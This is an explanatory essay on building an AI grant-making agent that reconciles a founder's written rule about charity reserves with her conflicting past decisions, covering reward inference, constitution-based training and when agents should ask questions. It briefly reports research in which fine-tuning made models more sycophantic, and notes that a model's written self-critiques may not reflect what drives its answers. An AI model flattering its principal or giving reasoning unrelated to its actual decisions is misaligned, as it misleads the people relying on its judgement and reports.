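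The same problem arises in statistical models that treat large errors as almost impossible, as the normal distribution does. According to *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015), the estimate can then settle on values that none of the evidence supports. The usual remedy is a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. The builder can do something similar for Lind by giving each source a 5% chance of being uninformative, in which case the probability of the evidence from that source is 0.3 whatever her view is. The probability of the moderate view then drops to 2%, and the strict and lenient views get 49% each. This describes what the builder knows much better, because one source is probably wrong and it could be either.

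For one source to prevail when the two conflict, the builder has to allow for more error in the other. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) allows for more error in the prior information than in the data. The equivalent for Lind might be to allow for more error in her written principles than in her decisions, but there is no statistical reason to prefer that to the reverse.

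### Four flights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually chosen cheaper flights in the past. The two sources give different weights to each dollar and each hour, and the table shows how each flight scores:

| Flight | Stated weights (−1, −9) | Revealed weights (−9, −1) | Average weights (−5, −5) |
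|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

The stated weights select the $9 flight and the revealed weights select the $1 flight. Their average selects the $2 flight, which neither set of weights ranks first.

That booking isn't necessarily bad. The $2 flight is 29 points worse than the best one if the stated weights are right, and only 5 points worse if the revealed weights are right. Choosing the wrong extreme would mean a flight 64 points worse than the best one. Alice may also want a compromise between price and time. Compromise is harder when the agent must either keep or break a rule that contains the word "never".

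The assistant can also consider every trade-off between the two sources. If the weights on cost and time always add up to 10, the $9 flight is best until the weight on cost passes 2.5. The $6 flight is then best up to 4.3, the $2 flight up to 8, and the $1 flight after that. The first switch comes at 2.5 because the $6 flight saves three dollars but takes an extra hour, and when the weight on time is 7.5, three dollars matter as much as one hour (3 × 2.5 = 7.5). If every cost weight from 1 to 9 is equally likely, the $2 flight has a 46% chance of being best, but each of the others has at least a 12% chance, so the assistant has a good reason to check with Alice before booking.

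The *additive method* instead produces a single set of weights by multiplying the weights from one source by a number and adding them to the weights from the other. In this example, the booking depends on that number. The assistant will book the $9 flight if it multiplies the revealed weights by less than 0.23, the $6 flight between 0.23 and 0.70, the $2 flight between 0.70 and 7, and the $1 flight above 7.

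Shah and colleagues used this method in their experiments with the vase to combine what the robot had inferred with a stated goal, such as reaching a door. It worked well when one source had information the other lacked. But they tuned the multiplier in simulations where they knew the true reward function, which nobody knows for Lind. They also tried starting from a normal distribution centred on the stated weights and got much the same results.

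A standard Bayesian calculation with normal errors doesn't solve the problem either. If the errors in each source have a standard deviation of one, it gives the $2 flight a probability of 92% and practically rules out the flights that Alice's words and her past bookings point to.

Adding weights can even lose something that both sources would have preserved. Suppose Lind's text favours health charities, her record favours education charities, and neither gives any weight to whether a charity publishes its accounts:

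| Charity | Health | Education | Publishes accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

The agent would choose A if it followed only the text and B if it followed only the record, so either way it would fund a charity with published accounts. If it adds the two sources' weights, however, it chooses C, which gets 1.6 points against 1 for each of the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to argue for combining the behaviour that the sources lead to instead of the sources' weights.

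### Mixing behaviour

Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* or MIRD, starts with two reward functions, such as one from Lind's text and one from her record. It then works as follows:

1. Pick a random number *b* between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of decisions. Each one follows the first reward function with probability *b*, and otherwise follows the second.
3. Use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that would produce the same average results as the mixed set.
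4. Repeat with new values of *b*, and keep all the resulting reward functions as the range of possibilities.

In the charity example, every simulated decision funds A or B, so any reward function that fits those decisions will also favor charities that publish their accounts.

This leads to a guarantee. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be how well an agent would do, by Lind's true values, if it followed the text or the record. An agent that follows any one of the MIRD reward functions will on average achieve

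$$V = \alpha V_1 + (1-\alpha) V_2 \;\ge\; \min(V_1, V_2)$$

for some *α* between 0 and 1. So it can't do worse than an agent that follows the worse of the two sources, even if nobody knows which one that is. The guarantee assumes that Lind's true reward function is a weighted sum of the listed features. It also doesn't cover an agent that averages the MIRD reward functions and then follows the average.

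The guarantee does not prevent MIRD from missing a better option. If Alice's true weights are (−5, −5), the $1 and $9 flights both score −50, and so does any mixture of the two. The $2 flight scores −35, but MIRD practically ignores it because neither source selects it.

MIRD can also produce strange reward functions. Consider an even mixture of $1 and $9 bookings. Anyone who dislikes both cost and time would prefer the $2 flight to at least one of those, so negative weights can't reproduce the mixture. With a weight of +2 on both cost and time, though, a noisy chooser would take the $1 and $9 flights about 49.5% of the time each. These weights reproduce the behaviour, but they describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying for longer. If the airline added a nine-hour flight for $9, an agent with those weights would book it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that matching behaviour in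 one environment isn't enough if the agent will later work in another, and Lind's agent will constantly see new applicants.

They also propose a variant with independent features, MIRD-IF, which can take each weight from either source. For Alice, this adds the combinations (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), both of which select the $2 flight. MIRD-IF therefore covers a wider range of things she might want, but it loses the guarantee, because a new combination can do worse than both sources. In the charity example, it could combine the health weight from the text with the education weight from the record, which would lead the agent to fund C.

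### Caution in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen where the agent can turn some flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or avocado toast. The agent can't undo any step. It tries to score well but avoids actions that would stop it from satisfying other plausible reward functions later.

In one test, the first source gave cake three points, the second gave toast three points, and both gave pasta one. With the additive method, the agent made cake or toast. With MIRD, it made dough and stopped, since dough is useful for both. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both high scores might be mistakes and pasta might be the best choice. Making dough is sensible progress if one of the sources is right, but if both high scores are mistakes, it uses up the flour needed for pasta. The builder has to decide how wrong the sources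 might be, and a more cautious agent will get less done.

When both sources favoured cake, every method except the Bayesian calculation with normal errors led the agent to bake one. That calculation gave cake an average weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake.

Another test gave toast one point in one source and cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points in the other. The additive method always led to toast. MIRD and its variant were less sensitive to the difference in scale, because a source that rewards only cake leads to cake however small the reward is. This matters for Lind because *k* is unknown, so a builder can't directly compare the size of weights inferred from her choices with the size of weights from her text. But MIRD and its variant sometimes left the agent doing nothing.

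For Lind's agent, the equivalent of making dough might be asking a charity for its latest accounts, which are useful whether or not she funds it. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated each test only five times, and their kitchen was small enough for the program to list every possible situation. The program also had an exact model of what each action would do. The builder can't list every situation a foundation might face or predict each action's effects exactly. The builder would also have to turn Lind's text into weights, and no finite weight can express "never".

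### Newer methods

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that the program know how its environment works. Like Jeon and colleagues, they multiply probabilities to infer one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop. On one simulated map, their program scored 95 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and near-optimal behaviour scores 100. Learning a separate reward function from each kind of evidence and averaging the functions scored 47.

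They also tested what happens when the program has a wrong model of one kind of evidence. When the error concerned comparisons, ratings or stop signals, the program kept at least 90% of its performance on the two maps in their main results. When it underestimated the noise in the demonstrations, it kept only 38–50%. Demonstrations are the closest equivalent to Lind's decision record, so this is a reason to measure her self-agreement rate before combining anything. However, the program had only one demonstration on each of those maps, and all the evidence came from simulated people, none of whom sincerely stated one thing and did another.

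Economists can combine the two sources without assuming they agree. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use people's answers to hypothetical questions to infer each person's type, then estimate from actual choices how people of that type behave. They applied this to older Americans, whose own predictions implied that poor health raises the chance that they stop working by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from actual choices were smaller, and the combined estimates were close to the estimates from choices. The method assumes that the same traits drive both the answers and the choices, and it needs data on many people. A company that builds agents for hundreds of grant-makers might be able to use it, but Lind's builder couldn't with her files alone.

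Another approach, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), uses language to find out which facts matter and demonstrations to learn how they matter. In the experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If someone says only "stay away", a language model uses the demonstrated path to infer what the arm should avoid. The model then marks the irrelevant facts, and training penalises the reward function for responding to them. *Masked IRL* performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

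That could be very useful with only 30 relevant decisions, but it clears up ambiguity without settling contradictions. It also depends on the text mentioning everything important. Lind's original rule doesn't mention existing grantees, so a program that used it to decide which facts matter could learn to ignore the fact that best explains her grants. Her decisions might not correct the mistake, because *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't show whether someone is indifferent to a feature or just didn't emphasise it. The builder should therefore look for unstated exceptions before using the text to determine what the agent pays attention to.

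## Building the principles and the decisions into a language model

A language model can read Lind's rule and her 200 files directly, so the builder doesn't have to turn either into weights. The quickest way to make the agent is to give a model both and let it work out what to do. The model then has to resolve any conflict between them, and different models do this differently.

Ellis and Huang measured this in their lottery experiment by giving an agent both a person's instructions and that person's 13 past choices. They looked at the new problems where the instructions alone and the choices alone had led to different predictions, which were 25% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% with GPT-5.4. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

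Ellis and Huang suggest that training methods explain the difference, because Anthropic's constitution-based training puts stated goals first and OpenAI's training on human feedback doesn't do so in the same way. This is a conjecture, since they compared two finished models that differ in many other respects. Whatever the explanation, if Lind's agent moved from one model to the other, it might start giving her past grants more weight without anyone having decided that it should. Even Claude followed the choices in a third of the conflicts. The builder should therefore write down which source prevails.

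### Four ways to build the agent

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new examples. The builder can use it on Lind's decisions or on her text, or can leave the model alone and put everything in the prompt:

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt | Lind can read the text, and any change takes effect at once | The model may read vague wording in a way she didn't intend |
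| Principles and selected past decisions in the prompt | The decisions show how she applies the words | The model may copy a decision she regrets |
| Fine-tuning on decisions | The model may pick up preferences she can't put into words | It also picks up her lapses and biases, and she can't find and delete them |
| Constitution-based training on the amended text | The model learns to apply the principles without a reminder | Every amendment requires more training |

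Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that prompts and training complement each other. Prompts are good for immediate context, but they may change only a model's surface behaviour, and a long history has to be summarised to fit. Training is better for stable, long-term preferences. Lind's principles fit on a page and she is about to amend them, so a prompt suits her case unless training makes the agent much better.

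### What one person's data adds

The best evidence on fine-tuning with one person's data comes from *PRISM-X*, by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). They invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unaltered Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The third also learned a separate set of numbers for each person, which was inserted before that person's questions. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the person in its prompt.

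For each pair of answers, the fine-tuning tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (d_1 - d_2)}}$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give the answer the person preferred, *d*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the answer they rejected, and *β* limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, *d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub> is ln 4, or 1.39, and with *β* at 1 the fraction is 80%. This is the same formula as for noisy choice, so it has the same weakness of treating every choice as evidence of what the person wants, including choices they would take back.

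| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the unaltered model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Unaltered | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came without any personal component. Adding one raised ratings by about 1.5 points out of 100, and its effect on first choices was borderline statistically significant.

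The last row is weak evidence against using a prompt for Lind. The prompts in the study described people's demographics or summarised their past ratings, and didn't give the model a rule to apply. They also led to shorter answers, and people strongly favoured longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. The researchers expect prompting to work better with the most capable models.

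Fine-tuning also made the models half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale, and people rated sycophantic answers higher. An agent that learned from Lind's approval could learn to tell her what she likes to hear.

Rating chatbot answers is very different from awarding grants, so the size of these effects may not carry over. A more basic problem is that only 30 of Lind's decisions involve the reserves rule, and nine of those would train the model to break it. The builder could remove the grants she disowns, but would first have to find out which ones they are and why she disowns them. Once the builder knows that, it would be easier to add it to her written principles.

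### Turning decisions back into text

A program can help to draft that text. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run constitution-based training backwards. They start with a person's choices between pairs of texts, and look for a list of at most *n* principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n$$

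Here *c* is the list of principles, *p<sub>o</sub>* stands for the original choices, and *p<sub>M</sub>*(*c*) for the choices that model *M* makes when it follows the list. The search has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each choice and proposes principles that could explain it.
2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
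4. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle picks the right text, picks the wrong one or is irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps the *n* best.

In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of ordinary human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched 27% of these reversed choices using its own judgement, and 66% when given principles that the method had drawn from 65 other reversed choices. A capable model can therefore follow written principles that go against its own tendencies, although the older GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same lists.

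They also wrote personal constitutions for two people, one based on 9 choices and the other on 12. Each constitution helped a model match the choices of the person it was written for, but not the other person's. However, they tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it, which makes success much easier.

Lind's builder would have to adapt the method. By default, its last step drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data. Lind's exception concerns 11 existing grantees out of 200 applicants, or 5.5%, so the method would drop the most useful principle it could find. Running it on only the 30 low-reserve files would solve that. The method also requires choices between two options, but Lind judged applicants one at a time. The builder could pair each funded charity with a refused one, though Lind may never have compared the two.

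Several lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well, and Findeis and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't show which principles the person used. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Preferences*. Someone tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot asks them to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotators preferred the longer answer and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive, but a program might infer from their choice that they like detail.

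Bell and colleagues therefore draft principles from people's written reasons and use the choices only to check those principles. They take half of the final list from general statements about how AI should behave, because people's choices rarely reveal a principle when all the available answers are already consistent with it. Similarly, if no political party has ever applied to Lind's foundation, no one can tell from her record that she would refuse to fund one.

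In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the resulting constitution to one drawn from choices alone. The survey doesn't show how much the reasons helped, because the general statements could account for this preference. Another 50 people, who saw the principles one at a time, had no significant preference for either set. A builder should therefore show Lind the whole text as well as the separate clauses.

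The choice of constitution also affected the models trained on it. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained on their constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other.

They call their lists candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify. For Lind, that means reading and approving the draft. She may also be wrong about why she made a decision, so notes she made at the time are better material than explanations she gives years later.

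### Vague words and broad readings

Models can interpret the same text differently even after it has been approved. In one study, He and colleagues asked five open models whether real chatbot answers complied with 56 rules from a published version of Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two rules, including one that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases.

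They measured disagreement by its entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give answer *y*. It is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. A four-to-one split scores 0.72.

Telling all the models how to interpret a rule usually reduced *D*. He and his colleagues based these instructions on principles that American courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or following the rule's purpose. Which instruction worked best depended on the rule. Without such an instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly. A model that reads "existing grantee" broadly in Lind's exception might include a new charity run by a former grantee's director. The builder can tell the model to read exceptions narrowly.

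Small changes in wording helped even more. In a separate test, one model judged cases using 12 interpretive instructions. One rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. When He and colleagues changed it to forbid only answers that "promote or condone" them, the average *D* fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But an answer that doesn't mention torture clearly satisfies the second version and may not satisfy the first. Most people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements aren't necessarily closer to what the author intended.

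Lind's builder could have several models apply a draft clause to the 30 files. Where the models give different answers, the wording is probably unclear, and Lind should say what she meant. She should also check some cases where the answers match, since all the models could have misread the clause in the same way.

### Past decisions as precedents

No clause can settle every case in advance, and courts have the same problem with statutes. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges. In his simplified picture, a judge starts with the written rule and then turns to precedents, which clarify the rule by showing how it applied to particular facts. If the precedents support more than one answer, the judge chooses one by considering values such as justice or good policy, and gives reasons that help decide later cases.

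This is another argument for putting a few worked cases beside Lind's rule. Her reason for the rule can then help where the cases don't settle the matter.

The comparison also shows why the builder shouldn't include all 200 decisions. As Caputo explains, a precedent can bind later judges who disagree with it. Judges know this when they write their decisions, but Lind didn't know that a grant she made on a busy afternoon might bind an agent. Only decisions she has reviewed and chosen should count as precedents. The others can stay in the record, with labels such as "mistake" or "do not follow" on those she disowns, so that a search of old files doesn't return them as examples.

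### Lind's amended clause

Suppose Lind confirms that existing grantees may have thin reserves, and that she refused three of them for other reasons. Her clause could then read:

> *Rule.* Never fund an organisation whose unrestricted reserves cover less than six months of last year's running costs. Do not count unpaid pledges as reserves. *Exception.* This rule does not apply to organisations we have funded before. Judge their applications as if their reserves were adequate. Read this exception narrowly. Knowing a new organisation's staff, trustees or partners does not qualify it. *Reason.* Projects that stop halfway can leave people worse off than if the projects had never started. We have seen how our existing grantees handle money, so we rely less on their reserves. *Precedent 1.* We funded an existing grantee with four months of reserves. It had finished two earlier projects on budget.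 *Precedent 2.* We refused a new applicant with five and a half months of reserves and an excellent programme. We did not know how it would cope with a shortage of money. *Conflicts.* If my past decisions conflict with this clause, follow the clause. Do not infer new exceptions from them. If I know an applicant's leader personally, send the application to a colleague, who will apply this clause as written. My grant to a friend's charity is not a precedent, and it does not make that charity an existing grantee.

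Without the last sentence, the exception would cover the next application from Lind's friend's charity, because the charity has now received a grant. One grant that broke the rule would permanently exempt the charity from it.

The two precedents are useful because the charity with less money got the grant, so a model can't explain both decisions by the size of the reserves and has to take the earlier funding into account. The instruction to judge existing grantees "on everything else" gives the agent a way to decide their applications, which it wouldn't have if the principle only allowed them to have thin reserves.

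### Training a model on the clause

The builder could put this clause in a prompt and stop there. If the model doesn't follow it reliably, constitution-based training is one possible remedy. In full, the procedure that Bai and colleagues used has six steps:

1. *Collect prompts.* They gathered 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest.
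2. *Critique and revise.* A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, criticised its answer against one of 16 principles chosen at random, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt, with a new random choice each time.
3. *Train on the revisions.* They trained a fresh model on all the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.
4. *Compare answers.* The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model then chose between them as a multiple-choice question, again using a random principle. They kept its probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, instead of recording only the winner.
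5. *Train a preference model.* This model learned to score answers from those comparisons and from 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.
6. *Reinforcement learning.* The main model answered more prompts, the preference model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The critiques in the second step were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. Bai and colleagues kept it because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. They also found that too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh, or led it to include stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to harmful prompts.

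When the principles belong to one person, the prompts should instead be grant applications. The 200 files are far too few, so a model would have to invent thousands more, many of them close to the six-month line. Lind should check a sample to make sure they look realistic.

Choosing principles at random would also cause problems, because Lind's sentences depend on each other. Any one of Bai and colleagues' principles was a reasonable guide, since they all concerned harm and many were very similar. But a feedback model given Lind's rule without the exception would mark down every grant to an existing grantee with thin reserves, so it needs the whole clause each time. It also needs a "does not apply" option, because the clause didn't apply in 170 of her 200 cases.

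The agent learns the feedback model's reading of the clause, but only Lind knows what she meant. She should therefore judge a few dozen of the comparisons herself before training starts, without seeing the model's answers. Where her judgments differ from the model's, either the model has misread the clause or the clause needs another amendment.

Fixed limits need separate treatment. Bai and colleagues found that their feedback model became overconfident when it reasoned step by step, and they got better results by keeping its probabilities between 40% and 60%. Labels in that range may work for judging how harmful an answer is, but they are far too weak for a charity that is plainly below Lind's limit. Even with firmer labels, the preference model would turn "never" into a score that other qualities could outweigh. A few lines of ordinary code can compare reserves with running costs more reliably,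 and the language model can be used for questions such as what counts as unrestricted.

### Checking each draft against the text

Another way to make a model follow the clause is to have it check each answer. In *Reflect* (2026), the model receives the whole constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles, and then criticises and rewrites it. This takes no training and works with any constitution, so if Lind amended her clause, the agent could use the new version the same day.

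*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this checking better. The models first learn the format from worked examples, most of which a larger model wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards revisions that are better than the model's first draft, and penalises first drafts that are worse than those the model wrote before training. Each exercise comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so the model has to learn to apply principles in general.

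The tests covered five models and used principles that had not appeared in training. In 82.5–94.7% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' answers to those of the same models given the principles in an ordinary prompt. It preferred them to answers from the prompt-only version of *Reflect* in 66.8–86.9% of comparisons. Human judges also favoured the trained models, though slightly less often.

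The trained models beat *Reflect* partly because they revised their drafts more often. When both methods revised, the five trained models won 55–83% of comparisons, and the results for two of them were compatible with no advantage. The trained models' final answers were also about twice as long on average, but they still tended to win when Bell and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

One of the models also beat a version trained with a constitution in 77% of comparisons on new principles. New principles are a hard test for constitution-based training because it teaches a model one fixed set. A model trained on Lind's exact clause might do better for as long as she kept that clause unchanged.

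The method provides no explicit way to give one principle priority over another, which is a serious limitation here. Lind's clause states priorities in words, but the trained model may not follow them. Lind could read the criticisms the model writes, but Bell and colleagues can't rule out that those criticisms differ from what drives its answers.

For a foundation with 200 decisions and a text that is still changing, a sensible starting point is a capable model with the amended clause in its prompt, a checking step before each answer, and ordinary code for the six-month calculation. Training is worthwhile only if the agent still gets cases wrong after Lind has clarified the wording.

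## Running the agent: when to act, ask or revise the principles

Sooner or later, the agent will have to apply Lind's amended clause to a case she didn't think of. Suppose a charity that the foundation has funded twice merges with one it has never funded, and the new organisation applies with four months of reserves. Lind told the agent to read the exception for existing grantees narrowly, so the rule forbids the grant. Her past decisions suggest she would approve it, because she funded eight of the 11 existing grantees with thin reserves, and this applicant is largely an existing grantee under a new name.

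### Four steps for a live case

1. *Compare the actions.* Work out what the agent would do if it followed the text, and what it would do if it followed the record. If the action is the same, take it.
2. *Do the work that is useful either way.* Request the latest accounts, review the budget and draft a letter, but stop before any step that nobody can undo.
3. *Ask Lind* if her answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption.
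4. *Otherwise follow the default and log the case.* A deciding agent follows the text, so it refuses. The log entry should give both possible actions, the reason for not asking, and the last date on which someone could reverse the decision.

If the merged charity's budget were hopeless, the agent would refuse the charity whether it followed Lind's written principles or past decisions, so Lind's view of mergers wouldn't affect the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no information value if the answer can't change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are.

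In the second step, the agent behaves like the kitchen agent in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper, which made dough and then stopped. Sending a refusal letter can close off an option if the charity will dismiss staff when it receives the letter.

The agent should also search Lind's files before it interrupts her. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search, ask or carry on with other work. If the answer is in the files with probability *p*, and each search would find it with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

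$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* at 60% and *α* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point another search takes more effort than it is likely to save. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because Lind can reply while it reviews the budget. If it then finds the answer itself, it should withdraw the question so that she doesn't have to reply, though she will still have received the notification. In the model, whatever the agent finds is correct, but an old email about a merger in Lind's files might record a one-off favour.

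An agent that is unsure what its task is should ask early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at set points during their work. In one set of tasks, where success meant that at least one of three attempts worked, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through, and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. Lind's agent should therefore find out whether the merged charity counts as a grantee before it writes a long assessment that could rest on the wrong assumption.

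### What an answer is worth

Alice's flights show how to calculate what a question is worth. Suppose, as before, that her weights on cost and time add up to 10 and every cost weight from 1 to 9 is equally likely. The $2 flight has the lowest expected weighted total, at 35 points. If the assistant knew her exact weight, it could pick the best flight every time, and the expected total would fall to 29.4. An answer is therefore worth at most 5.6 points. At her average weight of five points per dollar, that is about $1.12, so the assistant should not ask if she would pay more than that to avoid the interruption.

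She doesn't have to state her exact weight. The assistant could ask, "Would you pay $4 more to save three hours?" and book the $6 flight if she says yes and the $2 flight if she says no. This question lowers the expected cost to 30.3 points, a reduction of 4.7 out of a possible 5.6.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same idea to decide when a language model should ask. For a question *q*, they calculate

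$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where *b* is what the agent currently believes about the person, *V*(*b*) is the expected result of its best action given those beliefs, and *b<sub>y</sub>* is what it would believe after answer *y*. The agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of the question. Higher stakes justify more questions. With the same cost per question, their agent went on asking for longer when a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points than when a correct guess of an animal was worth 1.

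The value also depends on what happens if the agent doesn't ask:

| Without an answer, the assistant books | Expected cost | Most that asking first could save |
|---|---|---|
| The $2 flight, with free changes | 29.4 | 0 |
| The $2 flight, with changes that cost Alice 10 points | 32.9 | 3.5 |
| The $2 flight, with no changes allowed | 35 | 5.6 |
| The $9 flight, because her instructions say "shortest", with no changes allowed | 50 | 20.6 |

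Asking Alice is more valuable when she can't correct a wrong guess later than when she can change the booking for free. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes later corrections into account, and it asked fewer questions when users could make them. But the first two rows assume that Alice reads the confirmation, because a refundable ticket is no safer than any other if she doesn't.

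In the last row, the assistant has to obey Alice's text even though its best guess is a different flight. Lind's agent is in the same position because it must refuse the merged charity by default, however likely it thinks Lind is to approve the grant. It therefore has more to gain from asking than an agent that can act on its best guess.

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a fifth interruption in one morning is probably worse than the first. Their method can also ask too many questions. In a test with a very high penalty per question, it scored −0.96 points, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored zero.

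Lind's answers may be wrong too. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a rule for an agent that does whatever the person replies. It should ask only if

$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon$$

where *e* is its chance of error if it decides alone, *ε* is the chance that the reply is wrong, and *κ* is the cost of asking, measured as an equivalent risk of error. If *κ* is 2% and Lind goes against her usual view 10% of the time, the agent should ask only when its own chance of error is above 12%. The rule uses one value of *ε* for every case, so the builder should measure it on close calls, which the agent will mostly want to ask about.

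### Current agents ask too little, and often about the wrong things

A builder can't rely on the model to decide when to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents 130 incomplete requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant", along with a simulated user's history of 3,051 events. The agents could work out some missing details from the history but had to ask for others. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got everything right in only 48% of tasks. No agent asked for more than 44% of the details that only the user knew, and 23–40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary or repeated.

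When Claude Sonnet 5 had to look for gaps before it started, it asked for 85% of the necessary details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. However, the share of its requests that were useful fell from 60% to 43%. Newer models have similar trouble. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Across all models, 53% of questions were about something the user had already said.

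Two of Ning and colleagues' results are directly relevant to Lind. Agents made worse personal choices than usual when an instruction contradicted the user's habits, though only 11 tasks tested this. Agents given a longer history also asked fewer questions, but they were no better at noticing what they still didn't know. One model's rate of asking for necessary details fell from 34% to 21% as it received more history. Lind's 200 files could have the same effect by giving the agent enough material to guess with confidence.

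It is safer to make the agent look for conflicts before every decision, then discard the questions that aren't worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent chooses which questions to ask by calculating the value of each one. In household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Real people will be less predictable than the simulated users in either study.

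### Asking without steering the answer

The agent could ask Lind, "You usually support our existing grantees. Shall I approve this one?" That wording assumes the merged charity is an existing grantee, uses her past behaviour as an argument and makes yes the easy reply. A fairer version would be:

> An organisation we have funded twice has merged with one we have never funded. The merged charity has four months of reserves. Should the exception for existing grantees cover it? *If yes*, we can keep supporting work we know, but we would be funding a charity whose finances are unfamiliar to us. *If no*, we avoid that risk, but a programme we have supported may lose its funding. You can also say that you are unsure or want to see the file.

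The format comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose questions offered two options with a benefit and a drawback for each. The agent should vary which option comes first and withhold its recommendation until Lind has replied. It can then show her the relevant past grants and let her change her mind.

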